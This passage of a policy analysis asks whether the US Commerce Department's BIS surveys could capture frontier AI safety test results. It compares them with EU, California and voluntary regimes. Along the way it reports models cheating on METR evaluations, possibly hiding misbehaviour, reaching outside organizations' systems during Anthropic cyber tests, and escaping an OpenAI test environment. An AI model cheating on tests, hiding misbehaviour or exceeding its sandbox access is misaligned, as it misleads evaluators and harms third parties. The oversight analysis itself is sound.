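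BIS dealt with a milder version of this problem by using a fixed list of products in its space survey. But it also warns respondents in its rules that surveys have no set template and that a term's meaning may change from one survey to the next. That is harmless when one survey covers parachutes and the next covers drugs, but in repeated AI reports, a new definition of cheating could be mistaken for a change in the models' behavior.

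### Questions that would make the result readable

BIS would need to ask at least six questions to interpret a result like METR's. The last column shows how fully each could be answered from METR's published account and, in places, from Transformer.

| Subject | Question for the developer | Published answer for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version did you test, on what dates, and how does it differ from the one now in use? | METR had the final version and a "railfree" one, but does not tie the figures to either |
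| Safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and what were the results with and without them? | No separate results |
| Tools | What software, internet access, computing budget and instructions did the model have? | METR names its basic software and says that the wording of instructions can affect cheating |
| Attempts | How many tasks did you use, how many attempts did the model make at each, and which did you exclude? | Over 100 tasks; no count of attempts |
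| Scoring | How did you define and detect cheating, and what is the result if you count it as failure, count it as success or leave it out? | A definition and all three results |
| Uncertainty | What is the 95% interval for each result, and beyond what point is the test unreliable? | Two intervals, and a warning about the third result |

The form would also need space for the testers' overall judgment and the reasons for it. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, not on the time horizon. BIS usually avoids open-ended questions, but for AI tests it should let developers attach the full report.

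The power to compel answers would help here. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information. Since a Section 705 survey overrides such agreements, BIS could ask either OpenAI or METR for the unpublished details. It could also require results for each task instead of a total.

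Even a perfect form would not make developers run the same tests, because Section 705 does not clearly let BIS order an experiment.

METR also warns that a lower rate of cheating in tests of future models could mean that the models have improved or that they have learned to hide their misbehavior. METR says outsiders can't tell which from ordinary tests before release, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

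### What could BIS publish about five companies?

BIS normally protects companies by publishing only totals, but a total from five developers can reveal what one of them reported. Suppose BIS asks each developer how many serious problems its red team found:

| Developer | Serious problems | Already public? |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 3 | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes |
| C | 1 | Yes |
| D | 4 | Yes |
| E | 4 | No |
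| Total | 14 | BIS publishes this |

The first four counts add up to 10, so anyone who sees the total of 14 can work out that E found four. This could easily happen with AI developers, because they already publish many of their own test results. Publishing the average instead would not help, since a reader can multiply 2.8 by five to get 14.

A published total can also reveal one very large answer, even if no developer has published its own. If five developers report 90, 6, 2, 1 and 1, the total is 100. The developer that reported 6 can subtract its own answer and conclude that no competitor reported more than 94, which is within 5 percent of the largest answer. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one contributor could estimate another's answer that closely.

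Quarterly reports could also reveal a single developer's results. If the total rose from 14 to 19 in a quarter when only developer E had tested a new model, readers would know that E had found about five more problems. To prevent this, BIS would have to check each new figure against everything it had already published.

If a survey covered 15 developers, the most BIS expected in 2024, and they were of similar size, BIS could probably publish some totals safely. If it covered five, BIS might have to publish only general statements, such as that most developers tested whether their models could help with cyberattacks, or keep the whole report inside the government, as it did with the 2011 telecommunications study.

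Officials could still use the results without publishing them, and a small group is easier to question in person. But outsiders could not check BIS's conclusions. The public might see only BIS's statement that a model was or was not dangerous, whereas METR's readers can see that its headline number depends on how it scored cheating.

Developers could also publish their answers, since Section 705(d) does not stop a company from releasing its own test results. BIS could supply a standard public summary for them to use, but Section 705 does not clearly let BIS require them to publish it.

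### Would a quarterly report have arrived in time?

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 are a useful test of the proposed schedule. During cybersecurity tests dating back to April, its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. If the 2024 proposal had been in force, and assuming that Anthropic was above its thresholds, the dates would have looked like this:

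| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest incidents occur |
| 15 July | Quarterly notice due; Anthropic does not yet know about the incidents |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its test records |
| 24 July | It has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the affected organizations |
| 30 July | It tells the public |
| 14 August | Answers due if BIS sent questions on 15 July |
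| 15 October | Next quarterly notice due |
| 14 November | Answers due if BIS waited until 15 October to send questions |

BIS would have waited between two weeks and three and a half months after the public announcement for a formal answer. It could have asked Anthropic to clarify an earlier answer within seven days, but only after learning about the incidents from the announcement.

A faster reporting schedule would not have revealed the problem before 24 July, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. A deadline can only speed up reporting of what a company has already found. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the problem either. Anthropic found it in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

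BIS would also need to ask separately about accidents during testing. Otherwise, a developer could answer a question about red-team results by reporting how many cybersecurity exercises its model solved, without mentioning that the model had reached a real company's systems in the process. The deadline for reporting an accident would need to start when the developer discovers it.

A survey could have been more useful for getting other developers to check their own test records. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. BIS could have required every developer to say whether it had searched its test records for unintended internet access, how many runs it had checked and what it had found. If BIS had sent the question on 31 July, answers would have been due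 by the end of August. BIS would first have had to confirm that its existing OMB approval covered the request.

### Who would read the results?

BIS's survey analysts already compare what suppliers and customers say about each other. They could also send matching questions to an AI developer and its outside testers and compare the answers. If OpenAI reported no cheating on a test and METR reported a great deal, an analyst would know to investigate that test.

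The method would not catch every mistake. In the Anthropic incidents, neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the test machines had internet access, so both would probably have given BIS the same wrong answer. Someone had to read the records of what the models had done to find the error.

It also takes specialists to decide whether an attempt counts as cheating, or whether a safeguard would have blocked it. BIS borrowed specialists for the 2011 telecommunications survey, and for AI it could turn to the Commerce Department's testing center. BIS could run the survey and chase late answers while the center wrote the technical questions and reviewed the results. This arrangement would need no new law, and it should raise few confidentiality problems because both are part of Commerce.

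### What could BIS do about a dangerous result?

Receiving a test result under Section 705 does not let BIS delay a model's release, order the developer to add safeguards or take the model off the market. In 2015, BIS said the purpose of its studies was to produce findings and policy recommendations.

In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS suggested that test results might show a need for better safeguards, but did not identify a power that would let it impose them.

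Suppose a developer reports that its unreleased model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. BIS could ask for more detail, warn the Defense Department and urge the developer to delay the release. The military could decide not to buy the model. But the developer could still release the model without violating Section 705, because it had answered the survey.

BIS would have to use another law to go further. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Those controls are aimed at foreign countries and foreign citizens, so they are poorly suited to dealing with an American who might misuse a model in the United States. Another part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President allocate materials and services for national defense, but it is doubtful that this power extends to keeping a model off the market.

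A developer may be more candid with an agency that cannot respond by blocking its product, but this benefit is limited because BIS might still use the answers to enforce export controls.

### How do European information requests compare?

The European Union has a stronger power of the same kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from suppliers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to the models and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

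The office sent its first requests that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The Commission later said that all the leading companies had answered its safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

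The office has been slower to get a full account of the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic first provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it asked for more details, including the number of incidents, the models involved and what the companies had changed. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the answers arrived on 24 November, almost four months after Anthropic's announcement. That was slightly later than the latest date in the BIS timetable above.

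Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without being asked. But Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that her officials learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a complete picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own AI agents were doing. Europe's experience suggests that BIS would have had the same trouble with a quarterly report.

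The EU has a clearer advantage in checking what companies say. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including to its weights. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can tell the developer to turn off logging that would show what the experts did. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

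It is less clear how far these powers cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the office would not apply the rules during the test phase unless a model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the rules cover only models already on the market, but the law requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. BIS would not face this dispute, because Section 705 does not depend on whether a product is on sale.

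The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The office has, however, appointed a lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel of outside scientists. In early December, the Commission said it had so far sent only information requests and was reviewing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

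### California's law and voluntary testing

California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the BIS proposal, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

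Each developer publishes under its own name, which largely avoids the problem of small numbers. This does little to make results comparable, because developers choose their own tests and may remove trade secrets and security details. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

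Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That is much faster than a quarterly report. But the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July would probably not qualify. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives it no power to block a release over a bad test result.

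Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's center produces the most comparable results, because its staff can give every model the same tasks, use the same tools and score cheating the same way. They can also test models before release, since all five major American developers have agreed to give the center early access.

A developer can still refuse, withdraw or offer a version that differs from the one it later releases. The center cannot stop a release on its own authority, and the administration has kept the details of its testing framework secret. The developer's control over information may be another weakness of voluntary testing. METR cautioned that its evaluation was not "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI controlled the non-public information behind it.

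| | BIS survey | EU information requests | California's SB 53 | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Usually once | When the AI Office asks, plus incident reports | At each major release, and about quarterly for internal use | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| Comparability | Same questions, different tests | Same questions, and the Commission can run its own tests | Developers choose their tests | The center can run the same tests on every model |
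| Number of companies | Totals may expose a developer | Few developers of the riskiest models; answers confidential | Few, but each publishes its own summary | Five major developers; little published |
| Speed | 30 days to answer, then months of analysis | Almost four months for details of the summer's incidents | 15 days or 24 hours for certain incidents | Results possible before release |
| Expertise | Supply-chain analysts, with borrowed specialists | Scientific panel and independent experts, but possibly too few staff | An emergency-management agency receives the reports | Specialist AI testers |
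| Use of results | Recommendations | Corrective measures, fines and temporary bans | Penalties for breaking the law's own rules | Advice, unless another law applies |

### What could a better survey fix?

BIS could fix several of these defects by changing its rules and its form. It could require a report after each major round of tests and another within a few days of discovering an accident. It could adopt the six questions above, keep the definitions the same from year to year and accept full test reports. It could also question outside testers and have the Commerce center review the answers. BIS would need OMB's approval, and it would still have to show that safety tests belong in a study of the industrial base.

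Section 705 also allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, so officials could check a sample of test logs instead of relying on a summary. It is doubtful that they could insist on running the model, because that would create new information rather than inspect what the company already has.

Congress would have to settle that question if it wanted compulsory tests. It could require developers to give the Commerce center access to their models and let the center choose the tests. It could also require developers to publish a standard summary of the results, as California does in a looser form. BIS would then not have to combine five companies' results into a total to conceal each company's own.

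A power to delay or restrict a model would need the most careful drafting. Congress would have to specify which results justify intervention, who decides and how quickly a developer can appeal. METR's three figures show why a numerical limit alone would be risky. With a limit of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring but failed if METR had counted cheating as success.
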